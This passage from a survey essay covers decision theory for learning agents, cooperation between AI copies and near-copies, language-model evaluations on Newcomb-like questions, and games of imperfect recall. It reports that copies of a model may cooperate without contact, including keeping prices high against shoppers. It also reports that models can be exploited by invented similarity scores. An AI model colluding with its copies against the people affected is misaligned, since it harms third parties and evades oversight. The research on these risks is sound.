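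Bell and colleagues proved that even a softmax learner almost surely never settles on a policy in a three-action problem they constructed. The only ratifiable policy uses all three actions equally, but a learner that comes close to this mix tends to move away from it again. They suspected that the same happens in a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the learner's own probabilities, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. A learner that mostly plays rock finds that paper does well, switches to paper, and then finds that scissors does well. In their experiments, epsilon-greedy learners kept cycling this way, and each cycle took longer than the last. The learners could have avoided all losses by always playing rock, since the opponent would then always draw. But that policy isn't ratifiable, and the only ratifiable one, mixing equally, loses 3 a round on average.

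These results depend on the predictor knowing the learner's probabilities. If the predictor instead forecasts each actual choice with fixed accuracy, an ordinary learner observes only that taking one box tends to come with a million dollars, so it learns to take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) ran basic learners on Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that they learned the actions with the highest expected utility. The same kind of algorithm can therefore behave like an EDT agent or a CDT agent, depending on what the predictor observes. In an earlier paper, Oesterheld (2019) noted that when an overseer scores an agent's actions, the agent's behaviour can also reflect the decision theory the overseer uses to score them.

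Bell and colleagues' paper is a clear case of adoption. They thank the Center on Long-Term Risk and the 2018 AI Safety Camp, a research program for people entering the field. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds on their work, using agents that plan for the worst case among several sets of beliefs.

### Regret and the worse box

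Theorists often judge a learner that makes repeated choices by its regret. Suppose ten people advise you on chess moves and one is a grandmaster. Your regret is how much better you would have done by always following the best adviser. A good learner's average regret per round should shrink to zero, so in the long run it does at least as well as if it had listened only to the grandmaster. The advisers can also be algorithms, which makes this a standard of rationality for agents with limited computing power.

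In another interview with Filan, Oesterheld gave an example in which a learner that follows this standard chooses badly. There are two boxes. For each percentage point of probability you give to choosing the left box, the environment puts a million dollars in both. It then adds a dollar to the right box.

| | You get | The other box contains | Your regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always left** | $100,000,000 | $100,000,001 | $1 |
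| **Always right** | $1 | $0 | $0 |

A learner can bring its average regret down to zero only by choosing the right box almost every time, which means giving up nearly a hundred million dollars a round. This happens because regret compares the two boxes as if their contents were fixed, when the learner's own probabilities determined those contents. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem might accept this, but it is harder to accept for a learner that faces the same choice every day and could become rich by changing its habits.

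Oesterheld also dislikes the standard's reliance on randomness. A deterministic learner can't keep its regret low if the environment predicts its choices exactly and always puts a dollar in the box it doesn't choose. The usual guarantees therefore assume that the learner can randomize in a way the environment can't predict. This matters for game theory, where players try to predict each other. Theorists sometimes defend Nash equilibrium by showing that when regret minimizers converge, they converge to something like a Nash equilibrium. Oesterheld thinks the definition of regret already assumes much of that conclusion.

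### Hypotheses with promises to keep

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld and colleagues describe a learner that doesn't need information about the rewards that rejected options would have given. In each round, it chooses an option and observes only the resulting reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It considers a collection of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. Each hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it in each round. The learner also estimates the reward it will get.

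The learner has to satisfy two conditions. First, its estimates can't exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. If *e* is its estimate and *r* its reward in each round, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t)$$

must end up at or below zero as the number of rounds *T* grows. Second, as mentioned earlier, the learner has to keep testing any hypothesis that promises more than it expects to get. It does so by following the hypothesis's recommendation in some set of rounds *M*. If *h* is the promised reward, the record of the hypothesis is

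$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T}(r_t - h_t).$$

If the learner rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, this record must fall without limit across the rounds in which it does so.

Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives 1 if the learner's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A reasoner who knew every logical consequence of its own program would face a contradiction. If it knew that it would take the first option, it would know that the second gave 1 and take that instead, but then the second would give 0. A hypothesis that always recommends the first option and promises 1/2 is always right, so its record stays at zero. The learner can therefore reject it only finitely often, and from some point on must estimate at least 1/2. By the first condition, the learner must also earn at least 1/2 on average. Since the second option gives 0 whenever the learner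 takes it, the learner has to take the first almost all the time.

A deterministic learner also takes the left box in Oesterheld's example. A hypothesis that recommends the left box and promises its full value, scaled to between 0 and 1, is always accurate. For the same reason, the learner takes one box in Newcomb's problem, as an EDT agent would, but without having to calculate how likely the prediction is given each choice.

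The learner needs the promises because its tests can be unfair. Suppose one hypothesis always recommends the largest available sum, while another often recommends a smaller one. If the learner tests the first hypothesis mostly on days when all the sums are small, that hypothesis will have the lower average reward. Comparing each reward with what the hypothesis promised for that day removes this bias.

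Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such a learner with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account of virtual money and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The learner follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money and lose influence. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so one that has bad luck early on will eventually get another chance. A hypothesis can specialize by bidding only on the kinds of problem it is good at.

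This takes little computation beyond running the hypotheses, because the learner only has to find the highest bid. Logical induction, which partly inspired the theory, is much slower because it has to find a set of market prices that fits how the traders respond to them. But the learner has to be slightly slower than its hypotheses. Otherwise, one of them could work out the learner's choice in advance, recommend a different option, and promise the maximum reward. The learner would never test that hypothesis, which violates the second condition.

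Oesterheld told Filan he was not sure he could have written the paper without his coauthor Demski, who knew logical induction well. So the university group took the problem from safety researchers and also had their help in solving it.

### Short-sighted and slow to converge

The learner's objective counts only the reward in the current round, so it should take a blue box that gives a high reward today even if doing so reduces its rewards for the next thousand days. Oesterheld suggested extending the auction by paying each winner a share of later rewards as they arrive. A hypothesis with a good long-term plan would then have to bid less, because another hypothesis might win a later round and ruin the plan.

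The learner also never stops making mistakes. It can only test advice by acting on it, so it will sometimes follow a hypothesis with a terrible record. These mistakes become rarer over time, but that doesn't help much if a single one can be a disaster. Logical induction has less of this problem because it can test an unproven trader with a tiny amount of money, which hardly affects its beliefs.

The theorems also don't give a general rate of convergence. How long the learner takes can depend heavily on the allowances. In an example from the paper, the hypothesis in position *i* on the list receives 1/(*ni*²) in round *n*. Suppose the tenth hypothesis has the best advice, while another reliably earns 1/2 and bids that much. The tenth can't win until it has saved more than 1/2, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. If the allowance fell with the square root of *n*, it would take about 660 rounds.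 But the learner would give out about 82 units in total over those 660 rounds, compared with about 12 under the original rule. Hypotheses can waste that money on promises they don't keep.

Two such learners playing against each other can settle on many different outcomes, including cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* expresses hope for a theory of bounded rationality that could replace any machine learning experiment whose result it predicted. Such a theory would have to predict what a learner does after a realistic number of rounds, but the theorems describe only the limit of infinitely many rounds.

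## Cooperation between copies and near-copies

A company can run one AI model for thousands of customers at once, so two AI agents that meet in a negotiation may be copies of each other. Steven Brams in 1975 and David Lewis in 1979 pointed out that a Prisoner's Dilemma against someone very similar to you closely resembles Newcomb's problem, because your choice is good evidence of the other player's. Few people ever meet such an opponent, but Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that AI agents often will. Users tend to pick one of the few most capable models, and even models from different companies often make similar decisions and mistakes.

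Two agents that run on the same model usually aren't exact copies, because they have different instructions and often different tools. The practical question is how similar two agents have to be before cooperation makes sense.

### A score for how different two agents are

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against a near-copy, however small the difference. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) replaces the exact test with a graded one. Two designers each submit a policy, as in a program game, but the policies can't read each other's code. Instead, each policy chooses an action based on a single number that measures how different the two are. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that they came from the same code base.

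Suppose Alice and Bob each pick a threshold for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and their policies cooperate if the number is no higher than the threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both pick 1, the gap is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate and get 3. Now suppose Bob lowers his threshold to 0.9 so that he defects a little more often. The gap is now 0.1, so his policy cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.8, and Alice's only if its noise is at most 0.9. Bob defects 20% of the time, which gains him 0.2, but Alice defects 10% of the time, which costs him 0.3. If he lowers his threshold by *x*, for any *x* up to one half, he gets

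$$3(1-x) + 2x = 3 - x.$$

Larger cuts are even worse, and raising the threshold only makes Alice defect more. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. It works because Bob can't make his policy more selfish without making it less like Alice's. They could also both pick 0.5 and cooperate half the time, or both always defect.

With the right measure of difference, designers can reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows for programs that read each other's full code. But the proof uses an odd measure that is 0 for one agreed pair of policies and 1 for every other pair, so a policy can count as different from an exact copy of itself.

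More natural similarity measures rule out lopsided deals. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues assumed that the measure treats both players alike, that no policy scores as more similar to another than an exact copy does, and that a high score gives a policy no useful information about its opponent. They then looked at symmetric games in which each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In these games, if one equilibrium is at least as good for both players as any other outcome, it gives them equal payoffs, because a player getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. The designers therefore have no reason to hold out for a more favourable equilibrium, as they might in a program game, but they still have to avoid the one in which both players defect.

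Learning algorithms had trouble avoiding mutual defection. In experiments, two neural networks played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating was itself a complicated skill. Mutual cooperation was worth −1 and mutual defection −5. The networks took turns adjusting to do as well as possible against each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of about −5.26. A policy of cooperating only with similar opponents has an advantage only if the opponent already follows such a policy. Against any other opponent, the best response is to defect.

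Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues then added a pretraining stage that trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. With pretraining, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff was about −2.77, a little closer to full cooperation than to full defection. The networks cooperated almost fully at first, but less as they adapted to each other. Random opponents are also a poor substitute for opponents trained to exploit their partner, so a pretrained network may cooperate with opponents that are too different from it.

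This approach avoids the dispute between CDT and EDT by taking the designers' point of view. A designer's choice of policy changes the number the other agent receives, so even a CDT designer has reason to submit a policy that cooperates with similar ones. The dispute returns when nobody has fixed the policy in advance and an agent has to decide for itself whether similarity is a reason to cooperate, as language models often must.

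### When the other player might follow

Kundu and colleagues defined an equilibrium for agents that do treat similarity as a reason. In a similarity equilibrium, a player who considers switching strategies assumes that each other player makes the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise stays put. If two players both use strategy *s*, neither should expect to gain by switching to any other strategy *s′*:

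$$u(s,s) \ge b\,u(s',s') + (1-b)\,u(s',s)$$

The first strategy in each pair is the player's own. When *b* is 0, this is Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, the players choose the best outcome they can reach by all doing the same thing, as in Hofstadter's superrationality.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with our usual payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 3. A player who switches to defection gets 1 if the other follows and 4 otherwise, so cooperation is stable if

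$$3 \ge b \cdot 1 + (1-b)\cdot 4 = 4 - 3b,$$

which means that *b* must be at least 1/3. This matches the threshold for players whose intentions may leak. But those players can also settle on mutual defection, while here it becomes unstable above 1/3. A player who switches from defection to cooperation expects 3*b*, which is then more than the 1 from staying put.

The same reasoning helps in the Traveler's Dilemma from the first section, where two agents undercut each other until both provide the lowest quality. If both choose 7, each gets 9. Dropping to 6 gives 10 if the other stays and 8 if it follows, so undercutting doesn't help once *b* is at least 1/2. If both choose 0, each gets 2. Switching to 7 gives 9 with probability *b* and nothing otherwise, so that outcome is unstable once *b* is above 2/9. Kundu and colleagues analysed this type of game in general. By their formula, there is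 no similarity equilibrium when *b* is between 2/9 and 1/2, and above 2/3 the only equilibrium has both agents choosing 7.

Larger groups need more similarity for the same assurance. If ten agents each expect every other agent to follow with probability 0.95, the chance that all nine others follow is 63%. Kundu and colleagues proved that a player's shortfall from the best common strategy is at most the chance that someone doesn't follow, multiplied by the gap between the game's highest and lowest payoffs. At a probability of 0.95, this limit is 5% of the gap with two players and can be 37% with ten.

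### What language models believe about Newcomb-like problems

*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) tests models' capabilities and attitudes separately. Capability questions have answers that decision theorists agree on, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case. In one, Alice is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the question is whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. Attitude questions have disputed answers, such as whether to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two exact copies when one chooses first without the other seeing the choice. An answer to one of the 130 attitude questions can agree with EDT, CDT, both or neither.

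More capable models tended to give more EDT answers. Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues tested whether all models leaned equally towards EDT and the better ones were just better at working out what it recommends. They compared capability and attitude questions about the same scenario, and found that a model's overall capability still predicted its attitude after they accounted for how well it understood that scenario.

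Anthropic put the same questions to Claude Opus 4.7 and earlier models and found the same correlation. It published the result in the 2026 system card for Opus 4.7, a report on safety and capability tests, and said it ran the test to learn how future models might deal with copies of themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same finding from another decision theory evaluation.

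The correlation between capability on these questions and rejecting CDT answers is much stronger across Anthropic's models (0.97) than across OpenAI's (0.55). For Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts rejection of CDT answers just as well as capability does, so something else that changed between models, such as the training data, could be responsible. The correlation is weak evidence that EDT is correct, or that any sufficiently capable system will come to favour it.

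A model that gives the answer evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends may not accept EDT, because functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same answer to most of the dataset's questions. Under FDT, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI developed, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the reasoning it shares with its copies and predictors. When asked which theory was correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*.

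However, FDT doesn't explain most of Claude Opus 4.7's departures from EDT. Emery Cooper looked at 17 questions on which the model didn't fully agree with EDT, and thought FDT and EDT gave the same answer on 13 of them. Cooper left out another 16 questions that also measure something besides decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more like CDT than EDT, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as a CDT answer, but a model could easily say no without favouring CDT.

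### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues tested what models do in an actual game. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a given percentage similar to its own, and that both agents had the same information and wanted only to maximise their own points. They sampled each decision ten times. The payoffs were 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone, so the similarity equilibrium switches from defection to cooperation at 50%.

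With no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time. The models' behavior varied widely when they were given a similarity score.

| Model | Response as the score rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Moved from always defecting to always cooperating, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80% |
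| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then fell back to always defecting |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Chose at random throughout, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |

There is good evidence that some of the models calculated their own expected payoffs. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff from mutual cooperation to 5 or 10, the predicted threshold fell to 20% or 10% respectively. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully from scores between 10% and 30%. At high reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply at about 50% in the original game, as predicted. The models' written reasoning almost always referred to their own payoff and rarely to the total for both players, so they were mostly not cooperating out of generosity.

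The calculations depended on how a model interpreted the score, which the prompt doesn't fully define. Most often, a model treated 60% as the chance that the other agent would make the same choice for the same reasons, and assumed that the other agent would otherwise defect. That makes cooperating worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and defecting worth 1. In one sample at 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared 1.6 for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting, which fits the assumption that an agent that doesn't match will do the opposite. Under that assumption, cooperating is better only above 75%.

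Claude Haiku's return to defection at 100% similarity shows how similarity can support either choice. It reasoned that defecting was better whatever the other player did, that an identical reasoner would notice this too, and that both would therefore defect. An EDT agent also accepts that both will choose alike, but concludes that it should cooperate because mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.

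### Reasoning or reacting to a label

Other results suggest that cooperation depended partly on the wording. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when they were told only that someone had computed a score and that it was unavailable. When Kundu and colleagues described the same scores as percentages of difference, Claude Haiku stopped cooperating and Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference. In a three-player game where players could contribute to a common pool, the similarity equilibrium again predicts a switch at 50%. Gemini contributed at high rates from 60%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time.

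The most informative test used scores based on random noise. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that an outside process had tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and that the score was how often the two sequences matched. Although such a score contains no information about how either agent makes decisions, Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated more as it rose. GPT-5.4 mini kept defecting, as it did with every score. Only DeepSeek and Gemma generally recognised the score as noise, but when it reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. People make a similar mistake. In a 2004 study, they were more willing to help a stranger who supposedly shared their birthday.

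These results show that most of the models didn't check whether the score was evidence of anything, so someone could exploit them by inventing a high score. The models may still have reasoned evidentially, since a model can do a correct expected-value calculation with a meaningless score.

Similarity scores based on real tests had problems too. Kundu and colleagues measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers on several tests, then had them play the game with the resulting scores. The average payoff, where 1 means mutual defection and 2 means mutual cooperation, was 1.71 with scores from a personality test and 1.43 with scores from the Newcomb-like questions. The personality test produced more cooperation even though the Newcomb-like questions are much closer to the decision in the game. On a very hard academic exam, the models' answers differed so much that they almost always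 defected, for an average of 1.02. But when models read each other's answers and explanations and rated their similarity themselves, they gave high scores even on that exam, and the average rose to 1.62. Kundu and colleagues used relatively cheap models, mostly at low reasoning effort, and expect that later models may evaluate the source of a score more critically.

Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) studied a simpler case in which agents are told only whether their co-player will reach the same conclusion. According to Kundu and colleagues, Za et al. found that cooperation depended on whether an agent expected its co-player to share its reasoning, not on whether the two used the same model.

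In *A Game Theory for Foundation Models*, Meulemans and colleagues (2026) worked independently and gave agents the underlying evidence instead of a score. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents infer their similarity from a full record of their past games together, or of how each played against the same computer-controlled characters. The theory concerns embedded agents that form beliefs about their own and others' behaviour jointly, so when such an agent considers an action, its prediction of what similar agents will do also changes. Marcus Hutter, who proposed AIXI, is a co-author. The full record gives agents better grounds for judging similarity, but it also makes the cause of cooperation harder to identify, because an agent can use the record to predict its opponent in other ways.

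Both Carnegie Mellon studies received funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation and from a fund set up by Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety. The Center on Long-Term Risk provided computing for the earlier one.

### Whether correlation is a reason to cooperate

A CDT agent that sees similarity as mere correlation will defect no matter how high the similarity score is. Kundu and colleagues accept this, and offer their equilibrium as a description of how models behave, not as a standard of rationality. The case for cooperating is strongest with exact copies that receive the same input and use no randomness. Such copies always make the same choice, so neither can get the tempting payoff of defecting while the other cooperates.

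For near-copies, a lot depends on what "similar" means. Two simple programs that always defect agree 100% of the time, but if someone changed one to cooperate, the other would still defect. Most of the tests measured agreement rates, which are therefore a poor substitute for *b*. An EDT agent needs to know how likely the other agent is to cooperate given its own cooperation, and it can't learn this from a record of two agents that have only ever defected.

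Randomness weakens the link between the choices of even exact copies. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt have the same probability of cooperating but make separate draws. A copy's choice gives it evidence about the other's only if it is unsure of that probability. If it knew the probability was exactly one half, its own choice would give it no further evidence about what the other copy would do.

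Sampling each copy's choice separately also affects what models learn in training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Mutual cooperation was worth 1, mutual defection 0, defecting alone 2 and cooperating alone −1. The model made 16 attempts at each prompt, and the researchers scored each attempt by its average payoff against the other 15. If half of the attempts cooperate, a cooperating attempt averages about −0.07 and a defecting one about 1.07. Training strengthens whatever scores above the group's average, so it favours defection until every attempt defects and scores 0.

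The training also changed what the model said about decision theory in general. The model became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On the dataset's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The researchers had simplified the setting to make the effect easy to find, and they had no good estimate of its size in ordinary training. Still, the experiment shows that a model's attitude can depend on how its developer scores it, regardless of the merits of the arguments.

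A developer that deploys many copies might want them to cooperate, since its choice of training affects all of them. But their cooperation isn't always good for everyone else. In one of the training prompts, two market stalls could keep their prices up or cut them, and shoppers pay more if the copies cooperate. Anthropic noted in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that models inclined towards EDT may cooperate with each other without any direct contact, which could help with beneficial cooperation but also make some risks worse. An agent that cooperates with its copies whenever this raises its own payoff would also keep prices up in the market-stall case, so its developer would need a separate safeguard against collusion.

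## Players who forget or do not know which copy they are

An AI agent that runs in many copies may not know which copy it is, and an agent that loses its memory between tasks may not know how often it has done a task before. Game theorists say such an agent has imperfect recall, meaning it may forget what it knew or did earlier in a game. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of a regulator that wants to ban a harmful trading strategy that is hard to detect on the real exchange. The regulator also runs copies of the trading agents in a simulated exchange and fines any that use the strategy. An agent about to trade then has to consider how likely it is to be in the simulation.

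### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from an economics paper, Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver in a bar is planning the trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and passing both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and at either one the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness, a form of imperfect recall in which a player can't tell whether they have already faced the same decision.

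Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1. A driver who continues with probability *p* at each exit does better, with an average of

$$p^2 \cdot 1 + p(1-p)\cdot 4 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomizing can help copies of a program for the same reason. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give the example of a recommendation system running on many phones that can't communicate during the day. If the copies all follow the same fixed rule, they show the same content and the company learns little about what people like.

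The trouble starts when the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. Let *a* be the probability that this is the first exit. If the driver now continues with probability *p* here and at any later exit, the expected payoff is

$$a(4p - 3p^2) + (1-a)(4 - 3p).$$

If the driver is certain of being at the first exit (*a* = 1), the best probability of continuing, *p*, is still 2/3. But a driver who follows that plan reaches the second exit on two thirds of trips, so only 60% of the exits reached are first exits. With *a* = 0.6, the best *p* is 1/3. The driver therefore wants to change the plan on reaching an exit, even though reaching one was certain from the start. The only plan the driver would not want to change at an exit is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

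### Halvers and thirders

Philosophers have a similar dispute about probabilities in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga discussed in a 2000 paper. Conitzer and Oesterheld retell it with a car whose AI wakes up only when the human driver gets into serious trouble, and keeps no record afterwards. Half of all drivers are good and have one such emergency while they own the car, and the other half are bad and have two. On waking, the AI must estimate the probability that its driver is good. Halvers say 1/2, since the AI was going to wake up at least once with either kind of driver. Thirders say 1/3, since only a third of all awakenings happen with good drivers.

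Bets may not settle the matter, because whether the AI accepts them depends partly on its decision theory. Suppose the AI can accept a bet at every awakening that wins *w* dollars if the driver is good and loses 1 dollar if the driver is bad. If the driver is bad, the AI loses two bets, so always accepting yields *w*/2 − 1 on average. The best advance plan is to accept if *w* is above 2. The table shows when the AI would actually accept. A CDT agent considers only the current bet, while an EDT agent treats its choice as evidence of what it does at the other awakening, if there is one.

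| | CDT agent accepts if | EDT agent accepts if |
|---|---|---|
| **Thirder** | *w* > 2 | *w* > 4 |
| **Halver** | *w* > 1 | *w* > 2 |

CDT thirders and EDT halvers both follow the best plan. CDT halvers accept some bets that lose money on average, and EDT thirders refuse some that would make money. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe pairing CDT with 1/3 and EDT with 1/2 as correct to a first approximation, because each decision theory has several versions and not all of them work. We therefore can't use the bets to decide whether 1/2 or 1/3 is right unless we already know which decision theory to use. Conitzer examines this way of settling the dispute in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*

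The same pairings resolve the driver's conflict. Thirding assigns a probability of 0.6 to being at the first exit. A CDT agent considers changing only its current choice and expects to follow the plan at any other exit. Exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. A driver who passes the first exit gets 2 on average from the rest of the plan, so continuing is also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The agent therefore has no reason to depart from the plan.

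Under halving, the agent assigns probabilities to whole trips instead of to places along the road. Every trip includes at least one exit, so the agent learns nothing by reaching one. An EDT halver therefore maximizes 4*p* − 3*p*², as the driver did in the bar. The driver who wanted to change plans had combined a thirder's probabilities with the assumption that a new choice would also apply at the next exit.

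According to Tewolde and colleagues, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in a 2022 working paper that in any one-player game, neither a CDT thirder nor an EDT halver has a reason to depart from the best advance plan.

### Players as machines

Joseph Halpern argued in 1997 that an analysis of a forgetful player must specify whether the player knows its own strategy and whether it would remember changing it. Another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples shows why. You learn the result of a coin toss, then either stop and get 2 or continue. If you continue, you forget the result and must choose left or right. If the coin landed heads, you get 3 for choosing left and lose 6 for choosing right. If it landed tails, you lose 2 for choosing left and get 4 for choosing right.

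The best plan is to stop after heads, and to go on and pick right after tails, which averages 3. But once you see heads, you would rather go on and pick left, for 3 instead of 2. That works only if you later remember changing your plan. If you forget, you will pick right, as originally planned, and lose 6. The standard description of the game doesn't determine whether you would remember.

Halpern and Pass addressed this problem with their model of costly computation, in which each player chooses a program. They studied sequential equilibrium, which requires a player's strategy to be the best one at every point in the game, not just at the start. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* had defined it for ordinary games of imperfect recall, with players choosing once, before the game begins. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* also lets players reconsider during the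 game. What a player knows is now the state of its program, and a player may choose a program that forgets because remembering costs more.

In their version of the coin example, a simple program follows the original plan and averages 3. A larger program has the extra state it needs to pick left after heads, but that state lowers its payoff by 0.75 on every run. It averages (3 + 4)/2 − 0.75 = 2.75, so the simple program is the better choice before the coin toss. After heads, though, the larger program yields 2.25 and the simple one yields 2, so a player who could switch to the larger program then would do so.

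Halpern and Pass proved that this conflict can't arise if a change to the program affects its cost only on runs that reach the change, as happens when the cost depends on running time. If the larger program cost 0.75 only after heads, it would average 3.125 and be the better choice from the start.

Halpern and Pass conclude that the conceptual problems with reconsidering "largely disappear" when players are machines, though the absent-minded driver is an exception. Their proof assumes that a player reconsiders when its program first reaches a state. Suppose instead that at every step there is a small chance that a person will inspect the program's state and decide whether to replace the program. The person would have to reason like a thirder, because the more often a program visits a state, the more likely it is to be in that state when inspected. They say that a machine version of the driver's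 game then has a Nash equilibrium but no equilibrium that survives reconsideration. The dispute about probabilities thus becomes a question about when reconsideration happens, which an engineer can answer for a particular system.

### Equilibria within a single player

A player can have no reason to depart from its plan even when the plan is bad. Suppose you choose left or right twice and forget your first choice before making the second. You get 2 for choosing right both times, 1 for choosing left both times, and nothing otherwise. If you expect to choose left at the other decision, left is also best at this one, so you can end up with 1 instead of 2. The loss could be arbitrarily large if the reward for choosing right twice were larger.

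In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied two kinds of equilibrium for players with imperfect recall. In an EDT equilibrium, no player gains by changing what it does every time one kind of decision comes up, such as being at an exit. In a CDT equilibrium, no player gains by changing what it does on just one occasion, when it weighs the possible occasions as a thirder would. Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. With a single player, a Nash equilibrium is the best plan.

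The converses don't hold. Suppose the driver's home is at the third exit and worth 6, while every other outcome is worth 0. A driver who plans to take every exit gets 0. A CDT agent sees no gain in continuing once, because the driver would then leave at the second exit and still get 0. An EDT agent sees that continuing with probability 2/3 at every exit would be worth 6 × (2/3)² × 1/3, or about 0.89.

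A player's average payoff is always a polynomial in its choice probabilities, like 4*p* − 3*p*² for the original driver. The best plan is the polynomial's highest point. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues proved in 2023 that the CDT equilibria are the points with no upward slope in any allowed direction. For the driver who lives at the third exit, the polynomial is 6*p*²(1 − *p*), which is flat at *p* = 0, so that point is a CDT equilibrium. Standard optimization methods that follow the slope can therefore find CDT equilibria but may get stuck at a bad one.

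### How hard it is to find a good plan

A computer can efficiently find the best plan in a one-player game if the player remembers everything, but forgetting can make this harder. Suppose a game picks a random clause, such as "A or B or not C", from a logical formula, and you must say whether each variable in the clause is true or false. You win if your answers make the clause true, but you see only one variable at a time, and you forget the clause and your earlier answers. So to be sure of winning, you need a single set of answers that makes every clause in the formula true. Finding one is a classic NP-hard problem, for which computer scientists don't expect an efficient algorithm to exist.

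When there are several players, there may be no Nash equilibrium. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues describe a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first pick. The shot fails unless the picks match. Neither player can favour one side in equilibrium, because the opponent would exploit it. But if the goalkeeper dives each way half the time, the shooter does better by always picking left than by picking at random, since random picks fail to match half the time. The goalkeeper would then always dive left.

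The next table summarizes results from both papers and earlier work for solutions accurate to many digits. Problems in PLS, PPAD and CLS always have a solution, but researchers believe that the hardest problems in each class have no efficient algorithm. CLS consists of the problems in both PLS and PPAD. Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones.

| | One player | Several players |
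|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | Always exists; deciding whether a target payoff is possible is NP-complete | May not exist; deciding whether it does is Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| **EDT equilibrium** | Always exists; finding one is PLS-complete if each decision has a limited number of options | May not exist; deciding whether it does is Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| **CDT equilibrium** | Always exists; finding one is CLS-complete | Always exists; finding one is PPAD-complete |

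Lambert, Marple and Shoham, working outside FOCAL, proved that CDT equilibria always exist. Their paper, *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018), extended an idea of Piccione and Rubinstein's to games with several players. A computer can efficiently find a rough approximation of a CDT equilibrium for a single player.

In the 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues asked whether to prefer CDT equilibria because they are easier to compute. That is a practical reason at best, because a driver who takes every exit, and so never gets home, can be in a CDT equilibrium.

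### When a better memory hurts

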